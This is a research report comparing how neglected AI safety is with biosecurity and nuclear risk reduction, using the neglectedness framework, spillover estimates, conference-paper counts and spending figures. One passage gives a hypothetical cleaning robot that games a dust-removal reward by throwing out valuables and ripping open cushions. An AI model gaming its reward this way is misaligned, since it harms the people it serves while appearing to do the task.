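# Whether Government and Industry Spending Has Made AI Safety Less Neglected Than Nuclear and Biological Security

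## What neglectedness is and how it enters a comparison of causes

Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem already receives. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, use it to help decide which problems should get additional money or workers. They reason that people usually take the best opportunities first, so a problem that gets few resources should have more good opportunities left.

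Even within the movement, "neglectedness" has several meanings. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists three: that extra resources would fund more promising projects, that you care about the cause much more than society does, and the number of people or dollars now going to it. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry adopts the last meaning, the only one of the three that can be checked by counting, and also calls it "uncrowdedness". That name is less confusing because "neglected" usually implies that something deserves more than it gets, but a field may have little money because nobody knows how to make progress in it.

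In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Each of these dangers has its own field.

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its technical core is alignment, which means building systems that act as their makers intend, and control, which means safeguards that limit the damage if they don't. It also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and working on policy. People disagree about whether it includes ordinary product safety, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers.

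Biosecurity is work to prevent pandemics and biological attacks and to limit the harm from those that happen. It includes sequencing wastewater to find unknown pathogens, stockpiling masks, and developing vaccines. Government programs of this kind are called biodefense. Only part of the field focuses on the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic.

Nuclear risk reduction is work to make nuclear war less likely or less deadly. It includes arms control (agreements between states to limit or verify weapons), nonproliferation (stopping weapons and materials from spreading), and research on how people would survive the aftermath.

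This report tests the claim that AI safety is more neglected than nuclear or biological security. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a current guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts yearly spending at about $1 billion for AI alignment and control and $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics. These order-of-magnitude estimates cover only government and grant money, so they exclude whatever AI companies spend on safety. On nuclear risk, the essay *Against neglectedness* notes that an earlier 80,000 Hours profile rated nuclear security lower partly because it was "likely less neglected than other problems". Doubts about whether AI safety is neglected are not new. EA Forum posts discussed in 2022 whether it still was, and in 2023 what it would look like for that to change.

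### The formula

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first devised the framework in which neglectedness appears. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into quantities:

- Scale = G ÷ S, where G is the good done and S is the percentage of the problem that gets solved
- Solvability = S ÷ P, where P is the percentage by which the field's resources grow
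- Neglectedness = P ÷ D, where D is the number of extra dollars (or extra people)

When the three fractions are multiplied together, S cancels because it is on the bottom of the first and the top of the second. P cancels the same way between the second and the third. This leaves G ÷ D, the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give to one of two fields, one that already receives $100 million a year and one that receives $10 billion. The gift would add 10% to the smaller field's resources and 0.1% to the larger's. Suppose also that in both fields each 1% of extra resources solves 0.01% of the problem, and that solving either problem would be equally good. The gift would then solve 0.1% of the problem in the smaller field and 0.001% in the larger, a hundredfold difference due entirely to neglectedness. If solving the larger field's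 problem were worth ten times as much, the difference would shrink to tenfold. If each 1% of extra resources also solved ten times as much of that problem, the gift would do equal good in either field.

Nobody knows what a 1% increase would solve, so 80,000 Hours asks what share of the problem a doubling would solve. This introduces a small error, which a commenter on *Against neglectedness* calculated for an imaginary village. Cash transfers of $2,000 per villager have given each one 9 units of welfare out of a possible 15; $3,000 would give 12 and $4,000 would give 14. Doubling the transfers gains 5 units, a third of the possible 15, and an extra $1,000 is half of a doubling. The formula therefore predicts a gain of 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units. The actual gain is 3, because the first $1,000 of the doubling helps more than the second and the formula averages the two. For AI, pandemics and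 nuclear war, where any figure for solvability is a judgment call, an error of this size hardly matters.

80,000 Hours then converts each factor into points, two for every tenfold difference, so that analysts can add instead of multiplying. For neglectedness, it usually counts only direct effort, meaning resources spent on purpose to solve the problem, and it counts work done for other reasons under solvability. A problem that gets $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness, and one that gets $10 billion scores 2. By 80,000 Hours' own spending figures, AI alignment and pandemics differ by two points on this scale. Under the framework, a difference of three points or less in the total score is a close call.

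### What logarithmic returns add

The donor's example relied on the assumption that a 1% increase in resources does as much good in a small field as in a large one. The usual justification is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same benefit, whether from $100 million to $200 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. Under this assumption, the total benefit is k × ln(R), where R is the resources already in a field and k measures how much good a given proportional increase does there. One more dollar is then worth k/R, so it does a hundredth as much good in a field with a hundred times the money, provided k is the same in both fields.

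For the $10 million gift, the benefit is k × ln(1.1), or 0.0953k, in the smaller field and k × ln(1.001), or 0.0010k, in the larger. The ratio is about 95 instead of 100 because the gift uses up some of the smaller field's better opportunities. If benefits grew with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, a hundredfold difference in budgets would make only a tenfold difference in the value of the next dollar.

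Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, derives logarithmic returns by modelling a field as a large collection of separate problems. The model assumes that the problems' difficulty ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that their benefits are unrelated to their difficulty, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. There are then about as many problems that cost around $1 million to solve as problems that cost around $10 million. Each group is worth about the same in total, but the harder group costs ten times as much to solve. If a field starts with the easiest problems, each equal gain in benefit therefore takes ten times as much money as the one before.

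Cotton-Barratt also modelled a less orderly field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with effort spread equally over everything still unsolved. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work would be a fifth of what it was after 200, but in this model it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, though doubling the number of problems brought the factor to 1.9. The approximation is weakest near the beginning and the end of a field. In a companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt finds support for the approximation in data on experience curves, past research progress and drug approvals, which are easy to count, unlike averted nuclear wars.

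80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern, and its comparison of causes depends heavily on this assumption. In a note to its guide to pressing problems, it reasons that if AI risk gets 1% of the resources of global health, and the two are of similar scale, extra work on AI does about 100 times as much good. It adds that AI is less tractable than global health, and that the figure of 100 is an attempt to balance several conflicting considerations.

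### Objections to the measure

Because its terms cancel, the formula looks uninformative. An analyst who knew all three factors would already know the good done per dollar and would have no reason to split it up. If tractability is defined more naturally, as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, then scale times tractability gives the good done per dollar, and neglectedness drops out. Neglectedness then matters only as one of several influences on tractability, along with political opposition and the difficulty of coordination. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar point with a joke about multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, which would also leave the result unchanged.

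A commenter on the essay replied that the split is useful because the parts are easier to estimate and compare than the whole. This seems right for some causes and wrong for others. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, can estimate what a bednet charity achieves per dollar without adding up the world's spending on malaria. Where such direct estimates exist, they are better than the split. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says it built the framework for political advocacy, original research and fields whose methods nobody has studied well. Preventing an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war is that sort of problem, since there are no trials to consult.

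People disagree about how much weight neglectedness should carry. *Against neglectedness*, in the discussion below the essay, accepts that neglectedness roughly tracks value when all else is equal, but treats it as one weak signal among many. Much of the disagreement is about how the benefit of additional work changes as more gets done. Work on some problems yields almost no benefit until the last piece is in place. The essay's examples include eliminating a disease, and designing a friendly AI if any remaining flaw would still be fatal. Early and late work on such a problem are worth the same, so a donor learns little from how much others have already done.

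Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make a related argument about charities that fight poverty. They imagine a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker alone can't move it, so a farmer who expected the same result from the next worker would never hire anyone. Their historical example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Arms control can also depend on reaching a threshold, since a treaty that falls one vote short of ratification does not bind anybody.

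*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues that even where returns diminish, the more neglected cause does not necessarily have the higher marginal impact. Returns can fall at different rates in different fields, so additional work may achieve more in a crowded field where they fall slowly than in an empty one where they fall sharply from the start. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns are likely to fall more slowly for larger tasks. For example, building robust global governance can absorb far more work before the easy part runs out than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis can.

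Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201* (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), discusses a rule of thumb that the solvability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range, and warns that people apply it too loosely. Even if the rule holds, spending can settle a comparison between two equally large problems only when one field gets more than a hundred times as much money as the other. A difference in solvability could easily outweigh a tenfold gap in spending.

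Saulius Šimčikas (2020) argues in *A cause can be too neglected* that the first dollars spent on a very neglected cause may do less than later ones. Šimčikas had looked into causes on which almost nobody works, such as baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Whoever starts there has to build knowledge from scratch, hire beginners with no one to train them, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Šimčikas calls this a minor argument and says the value of finding out whether the cause is promising can outweigh it. A commenter suggested that a low solvability score already accounts for the problem.

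Donny Feng (2026) generalizes the point to an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a stretch of rising returns, and then a leveling off. Feng's main example is solar power, but another is AI safety laws, which become more effective as more places adopt the same standard. None of the three fields is in the position of baitfish today. But if AI safety spent its early money on training researchers and founding organizations, a tenfold rise in funding need not have cut the value of the next dollar tenfold, and at some stages may have raised it.

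The most damaging mistake for the claim about AI may be to measure importance for a broad problem but spending for a narrow one, which *ITN 201* warns against. An analyst who counts every possible AI catastrophe under scale, but only grants labeled "AI safety" under resources, will make the field look more neglected than it is. Lizka recommends using the same definition of the problem throughout. Comparing spending from a single year, country or type of funder can also mislead if it covers most of the money in one field and little of it in another. Comparing only donors' spending has this problem, because governments have paid for nuclear and biological security for decades.

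Even an exact count of spending would not tell a donor where to give, because neglectedness is only a proxy for the value of the next dollar. Take the figures of $1 billion for AI alignment and $10 billion for pandemics, and assume the two problems are equally large. If doubling the pandemic budget would remove ten times as big a share of its problem as doubling the AI budget would, the next dollar does the same good in either field. This case is plausible, since 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI first, calls pandemic prevention unusually solvable and says it is much harder to know whether work on AI risk is making progress.

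## Whether work done for other reasons counts

Much of the work that helps with a problem is done by people with other goals, which 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. It gives the example of aging. Few institutes look for ways to prevent the causes of aging, but biomedical researchers answer related questions and develop better methods, and most of the progress probably comes from them. AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security all receive some indirect effort.

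80,000 Hours used to count both direct effort and indirect effort (work done for other reasons) when scoring how neglected a problem is. It stopped counting indirect effort because measuring the resources that might solve a problem by accident "proved impractical", according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It now accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score, which depends on what doubling direct effort would achieve. If most of the useful work is indirect, the solvability score should be lower, because doubling direct effort adds little to the total and other groups have probably already tried many of the promising approaches.

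The alternative is to use weighted effort in both factors. The analyst multiplies each dollar by an estimate of how much it helps with the problem, adds up the results, and works out what doubling that total would achieve. 80,000 Hours expects this to give roughly the same answer as its own rule if the analyst applies it consistently.

### Why the two methods don't mix

Suppose a field gets D dollars of direct effort and I dollars of indirect effort, with I already weighted for usefulness. Under logarithmic returns, the total benefit is k × ln(D + I), so one more direct dollar is worth k ÷ (D + I). An analyst can get this value by measuring both neglectedness and solvability against weighted effort, D + I, or by measuring both against direct effort alone. In the first case, neglectedness is 1 ÷ (D + I) and solvability is k. In the second, neglectedness is 1 ÷ D, and solvability is k × D ÷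 (D + I) because a 1% increase in direct effort raises total effort by less than 1%. Multiplying neglectedness by solvability gives k ÷ (D + I) in both cases.

The two methods match exactly only for small increases. If a field gets $1 billion of direct effort and $9 billion of weighted indirect effort, doubling the direct part adds $1 billion, which raises the total by 10% and is worth 0.095k. Doubling the whole $10 billion is worth 0.69k, or 0.069k per billion. The two results differ by almost 40%, or about a quarter of a point on 80,000 Hours' scale.

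An analyst who takes one factor from each method can make a much larger mistake. Suppose field A gets $2 billion of direct effort and nothing else, field B gets $1 billion of direct effort and $9 billion of weighted indirect effort, and k is the same in both. The table uses the formula for small increases to give the value of extra money, in units of k per billion dollars.

| Effort counted | Field A | Field B |
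|---|---|---|
| Direct in both factors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted in both factors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Direct for neglectedness, weighted for solvability | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted for neglectedness, direct for solvability | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Extra money does five times as much good in field A as in field B. The third row reverses the ranking because it leaves out field B's $9 billion. The fourth row counts the same $9 billion against field B twice, which makes field A look fifty times better.

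Published spending figures for the three fields are easy to compare wrongly because some are adjusted for quality and others are not. Among 80,000 Hours' profiles, *Nuclear weapons* puts current spending at around $1 billion a year "quality-adjusted", a measure of weighted effort. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* uses a "guesstimated quality adjustment" to reduce spending of several billion dollars a year to about $1 billion. The newer *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites growth in US biodefense spending from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion, without adjusting it. The difference in method would account for much of the gap if someone compared the $1 billion for nuclear weapons with the $27 billion for biodefense and concluded that nuclear security is 27 times as neglected as pandemic prevention.

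### Leech's estimate for AI

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much work contributes indirectly to AI safety. Effective altruists had been quoting very low figures for the size of the field, such as fewer than 100 people in 2017. Leech thought these figures left out a lot of useful academic research.

Leech's argument starts with "EA safety", meaning the work of effective altruist research groups, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. It was small even compared with a single academic subfield. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, and Leech knew of 37 who did such work full-time. A review of the field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

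Leech then claims that work on making AI more capable overlaps with work on making today's systems safe. A system that reliably breaks when its input contains a little noise is both unsafe and not very useful, so researchers who make it robust are doing both kinds of work. In a later review of the post, Leech borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel about a house-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions to find more dust. Nobody would want to use that robot, so a company that hopes to sell cleaning robots must first solve a small alignment problem.

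The argument also depends on work on today's systems carrying over to far more advanced ones. Leech assumes only that some of it does. Research on transparency, meaning ways to see what a model has learned, may carry over. It was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a survey by Evan Hubinger. If both overlaps exist, some academics are in effect doing long-term safety research, and AI safety is less neglected than the usual figures imply. Leech also predicts that academics will do more safety work over time and may eventually do far more than effective altruists.

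To put a number on the academics' contribution, Leech uses this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety
- C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities
- S is the share of AI work that is on short-term safety
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

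Leech multiplies SR by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, roughly estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. The model then treats a unit of this work as 80% less effective than one aimed explicitly at advanced AI, a discount that Leech considered very high and chose for the sake of argument. The model also leaves out industry, academics in other subjects, and some advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones.

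None of the four shares is known. Leech guessed at them in an online model and warned readers not to trust its average outputs. As an illustration, if there were 90,000 academics, with C at 0.8, S at 0.05, and both CS and SL at 0.1, the first term would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and the second would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so SR would be 0.013. That would equal 1,170 people before the discount and 234 after it. The discounted figure is about twice the 110 researchers in the 2019 review.

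The estimate depends much less on the size of academia than on the guesses. With the same shares, 84,000 academics would give 218 people after the discount and 103,000 would give 268. But SL appears in both terms, so halving it halves the estimate, and if short-term work contributes nothing to long-term safety, the estimate is zero. The discount matters just as much. At 98% instead of 80%, the 1,170 people count as 23, about a fifth of the 110. At a discount of about 91%, the academics would contribute as much as the 110.

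### How large the discount should be

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. In a comment on Leech's post, he argued that alignment probably needs really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He estimated that EA safety did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. If the 110 researchers did 70%, the other 30% is equivalent to the work of about 47 people. Reducing 1,170 to 47 requires a discount of 96%.

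Shlegeris also used Leech's own evidence. To check the model, Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer goals from behavior. Leech also named two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech answered that the nine were only what came to mind and a systematic search would find many more. Nobody in the discussion had done that search, so the exchange counts slightly against the 80% figure but doesn't establish what should replace it.

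Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of catastrophic risk from AI. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. With the illustrative inputs, a 10% loss gives 1,053 people and a 98% loss gives 23. Vojta added that a large loss would be no reason to ignore academia, because getting academics to do the work for the right reasons would then add a lot.

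The discount probably differs between topics. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics said that companies have enormous commercial incentives to make systems robust, and concluded that much of the safety work donors were paying for was not neglected. The commenter also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models work internally, because its main goal was to increase users' trust. On this view, a single value of SL is misleading, because the overlap is large for robustness and close to zero for most work on explanations.

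Leech's formula also counts people whose work may make the problem worse. With the illustrative inputs, 720 of the 1,170 people work on capabilities (the formula's first term). One critic said that most mainstream AI research either advances capabilities more than safety or advances both equally, while nearly all EA safety work advances safety more. An analyst who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous could give some of those 720 people a negative weight.

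### Why spillover may leave the ranking unchanged

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but said it applies to most fields. Spillover from other work lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more of it than the fields it competes with. Todd expected the effect to be larger for causes that look very small, so AI safety should probably look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals.

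The estimates of direct spending are $1 billion a year for AI alignment and $10 billion for pandemics. If indirect work adds four times the direct amount to each, the totals are $5 billion and $50 billion, and AI is still ten times as neglected. If it adds $4 billion to each, the totals are $5 billion and $14 billion, and AI is less than three times as neglected. If it adds $4 billion only to AI, AI is twice as neglected.

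Leech made an estimate only for AI. Biosecurity also has large related fields, including vaccine research and ordinary public health. 80,000 Hours puts global health spending at about $300 billion a year, and if even 2% of that helped against catastrophic pandemics, it would amount to $6 billion. An estimate for nuclear war would require deciding whether ordinary diplomacy and nuclear weapons budgets reduce or raise the risk, and by how much. There is no obvious reason to expect that AI safety, relative to its size, benefits the most from work done for other reasons.

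Leech accepts that spillover that was uniform across causes wouldn't change their ranking, but says the absolute amount still matters because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them. Asked whether the estimate should change the priority of AI safety, Leech answers "Probably not". Even a larger field would be tiny next to the investment in AI capabilities, and small relative to the problem's importance. That is a reason to do more safety work, but it doesn't show that AI is more neglected than pandemics or nuclear war. In the later review, Leech judged that the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

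### Testing the forecast against conference papers

Leech's forecast is easier to check than the estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 on as AI safety. The share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

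The classifier's definition of safety covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models. It puts papers on truthfulness, reliability and explaining AI decisions in a second class, papers on ethics and fairness in a third, and everything else under general capabilities. This definition is narrower than Leech's idea of relevant work, which included parts of algorithmic fairness, but it still covers 17 topics, from interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The classifier sorts papers by subject, so a paper on jailbreaks counts whether its authors were worried about catastrophe or about chatbots producing embarrassing output.

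The researchers then searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available did, or 16%. Papers linked to these groups increased 30-fold, while papers with no known link increased from 4 to 804.

This fits Leech's forecast that outsiders would overtake the dedicated field, at least by number of papers. But the outsiders may include companies, so it doesn't show that academics overtook the field. One of Leech's critics had predicted that industry would get involved even if academia never did. The researchers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, so counting conference papers may understate how much the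 dedicated groups do.

The value of the outsiders' papers is less clear. With Leech's 80% discount, the 804 papers count as 161, about the same as the 150 from tracked groups. With a 98% discount, they count as 16. The classifier has already removed most of the irrelevant research, so a discount meant for merely adjacent work is probably too harsh. But the researchers did not score papers for relevance to extinction risk, because they found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it too. Another of Leech's commenters expected the discount to grow over time, because general AI research keeps branching out, mostly away from alignment.

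A paper can also be direct effort even if no tracked organization is behind it. A university group with no link to the safety movement may study deceptive models because its members fear them, and a list of familiar organizations would miss that work. The tracked organizations, meanwhile, include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety teams have commercial as well as safety reasons for their research.

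A broader definition gives a much larger field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group that tracks emerging technology, reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO identified them with a classifier it trained to capture "everything in the ballpark", including AI security. ETO's *AI safety* page, which runs to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 in all. By the conference count, safety papers were just under 1% of those accepted from 2019 to 2023. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because ETO also covers journals and many other venues, but switching from the conference count to ETO's would roughly double the estimate of AI safety's share of research.

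### Neglected solutions

Totals for a whole field also don't show how unevenly work is spread within it. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences, 657 were about interpretability, 457 were about alignment training, and only 9 were about control. If a safe system needs several of these things, a lot of work on one doesn't make up for too little work on another. Control research may be common outside the conferences, though, so the small number doesn't prove that it is neglected.

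Linsefors and Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue that analysts should count the resources going to each solution instead of each problem. In their nuclear example, donors and governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that amount on limiting the harm if prevention fails. The nonprofit ALLFED studies foods that people could produce without sunlight, which could save many from starvation. A donor who rejected the whole field as crowded would overlook this work.

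Some commenters were skeptical. One, who works in biotechnology, warned that a neglected solution to a popular problem may be neglected for a good reason. A company that makes sensors from an unusual kind of molecule may have few competitors using that molecule but many offering other ways to run the same test. Another said that the post's climate example, protecting rainforests, was wrong because natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. A third said that causes are just clusters of solutions, which people can define as broadly or narrowly as suits the decision. Someone choosing a career needs a broad cluster because the best solutions will change within a few years, while a donor with money to give now can use a narrow one.

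Oesterheld argues in an essay first published in 2017 that a count of dollars or people is little help in judging the value of the next dollar unless one also knows how the field's returns change as effort grows. Weighting the count does not solve this problem, and indirect effort makes it harder. The formulas above treat indirect effort as a substitute for direct effort, so more of it always lowers the value of the next direct dollar. But if a young field first needs trained researchers and tools, general AI research can supply some of them, and may then make the next dollar of safety work more valuable.

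### The consistency test

A comparison of AI safety with biological and nuclear security should use the same purpose test, weighting and year for all three fields.

The purpose test determines what counts as direct effort. If only work meant to prevent a catastrophe counts, the analyst should exclude research that makes hospital AI more reliable, routine flu care, and the general running of embassies. If ordinary product safety counts for AI, ordinary disease control should count for biosecurity. The problem should also be defined equally broadly in each field, because 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole partly because it was singled out as a promising part of that field.

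Weighting is optional, but an analyst who discounts academic AI research by 80% also has to estimate discounts for vaccine research and diplomacy. If no one can defend those estimates, it is safer to compare only direct effort in all three fields and account for spillover from other work when assessing solvability. The $1 billion figure for nuclear security is not comparable with an unweighted figure for either of the other fields.

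The year of a figure matters most for AI, because safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Comparing a 2023 figure for AI safety with a 2026 figure for biodefense would make AI safety look more neglected than it is.

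## Published dollar estimates for the three fields

AI safety's reputation as a neglected field comes from a few spending estimates that effective altruists made between 2017 and 2022. People still repeat these figures, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the field has since grown many times over.

### AI safety

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) is one of the earliest counts. It covers organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (extinction or an equally permanent disaster) from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all the work. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Later writers quote $9.09 million for that year. Most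 of the difference may be the $1 million that Farquhar assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, which had not published its budget.

These totals include company spending. Farquhar estimated how much time company researchers spent on safety, partly by asking them, and priced each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. DeepMind had only three or four such researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The totals leave out computer scientists who worked on related topics, such as verification and transparency, for reasons other than safety. Farquhar also warned that a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without having ten times the impact.

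80,000 Hours used similar figures. Wiblin, in an early version of its AI profile, put annual funding at $10 million and scored the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours put funding for 2019 at less than $50 million, which fits its separate estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety that year. It based that estimate on the grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later version of the 80,000 Hours profile, used the top of that range, about $50 million.

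The most detailed later count is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. McAleese worked mainly from the grant databases of donors concerned about catastrophic risk. His total for 2024 was $111.2 million, more than ten times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. The total isn't purely philanthropic, because it includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund that several AI companies started. It excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

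McAleese estimated the cost of those teams separately, at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese guessed how many people worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, and multiplied by roughly twice the typical salary. The multiplier came from the tax returns of two safety nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. McAleese thought the result was probably too low, because companies spend far more on computing than nonprofits do. The estimate is also old, dating from when Anthropic had 164 employees.

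The grant totals mostly count money in the year it was committed. For example, an $11 million grant to a research center at Berkeley counts entirely in 2021, although it pays for five years of work. Farquhar tried to count money when organizations spent it, so the two sets of figures don't quite form a single series. McAleese also left out a cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, received in 2021. The donation was worth $665 million, six times the 2024 total. A commenter calculated that the field's funding would rise by about half if the institute gave away 10% of the money each year.

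80,000 Hours now puts annual spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion, which is nine times McAleese's total for 2024 and would lower Wiblin's neglectedness score from 8 to 4. Some of the increase is real, but the figure is also an upper estimate, and 80,000 Hours says the true amount could be a lot lower. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the number.

### Biosecurity

Ord's best-known figure for biosecurity covers only a tiny part of the field. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a budget of about $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments were already spending billions on biosecurity, so comparing this figure with Ord's range for AI would wrongly make biosecurity look like the more neglected field.

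Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who wrote an earlier 80,000 Hours profile, tried to estimate spending across the whole field and arrived at the quality-adjusted $1 billion. Most of that comes from work that is unusually useful against the worst catastrophes but doesn't specifically target them. 80,000 Hours has moved Lewis's estimate to a note in its current pandemic profile. The summary now cites the unadjusted US figures and an April 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating outbreaks.

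80,000 Hours also starts from the $130 billion in its guide to pressing problems, where it gives a figure of $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics. It discounts the larger sum because most of the money wouldn't help against a new engineered disease. Some pays for vaccines against known diseases, for example, and some for defenses against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The size of the discount is based on Lewis's estimate, which is listed as $1 billion to $10 billion in the guide but as about $1 billion in the pandemic profile. The guide uses the top of the range. 80,000 Hours adds that the efforts that seem most effective against the worst cases probably get less than $100 million.

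80,000 Hours has published figures for "pandemic spending" that range from under $100 million to $130 billion, a more than thousandfold difference.

### Nuclear war

An older 80,000 Hours profile put quality-adjusted spending on nuclear risk at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The unadjusted total was probably $10 billion or more, but 80,000 Hours reduced it because much of the money was spent on protecting one country or giving it an advantage over another. Much of the rest went to preventing proliferation, which has little to do with a war involving hundreds of nuclear detonations.

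The current 80,000 Hours profile still guesses that governments spend about $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk, but now counts this as $1 billion. This moves the published figure to the bottom of its old range without any evidence that governments are spending less. 80,000 Hours says it is "extremely uncertain" about the number.

The budgets it lists total a little under $4 billion, not $10 billion. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, spends about $2.5 billion on nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US military, has about $1 billion. The US arms control bureau, the organization behind the nuclear test ban and two United Nations bodies make up the rest of that total. The other $6 billion would have to come from governments such as Russia's and China's, whose finances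 are opaque, or from the $19.8 billion that the Nuclear Security Administration spends on modernizing weapons, and people dispute whether that money reduces the risk at all.

### Where the counting rules differ

People often suspect that the AI figures in these comparisons leave out spending by companies and on related research, while the nuclear and biological figures include general government programs. The table shows whether this is true of the main estimates.

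| Estimate | Amount per year | Companies' own work | Work done for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, forecast for 2017 | $10.5 million | Included | Excluded |
| AI safety, 2020 | About $50 million | Not stated | Excluded |
| AI safety, 2024 | $111 million | Excluded | Excluded |
| AI safety, 2026 guide | $1 billion | Excluded | Not stated |
| Pandemics, Lewis | About $1 billion | Not stated | Included at a discount |
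| Pandemics, 2026 guide | $10 billion | Excluded | Included at a discount |
| Nuclear war, current profile | $1 billion | Excluded | Included at a discount |

The suspicion is only partly right about companies. Farquhar counted their spending, and 80,000 Hours leaves it out for pandemics and nuclear war as well as for AI. This omission probably distorts the AI figure more than the nuclear one, though, because AI companies run their own safety teams, while 80,000 Hours doesn't think the private sector is a major source of money for reducing nuclear risk.

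The mismatch is much clearer in how the estimates treat work done for other reasons. 80,000 Hours counts about 10% of the $10 billion it thinks governments spend on nuclear risk, and between 1% and 8% of the $130 billion for pandemics. The AI estimates up to 2024 exclude what companies and universities spent on making AI more reliable for ordinary purposes.

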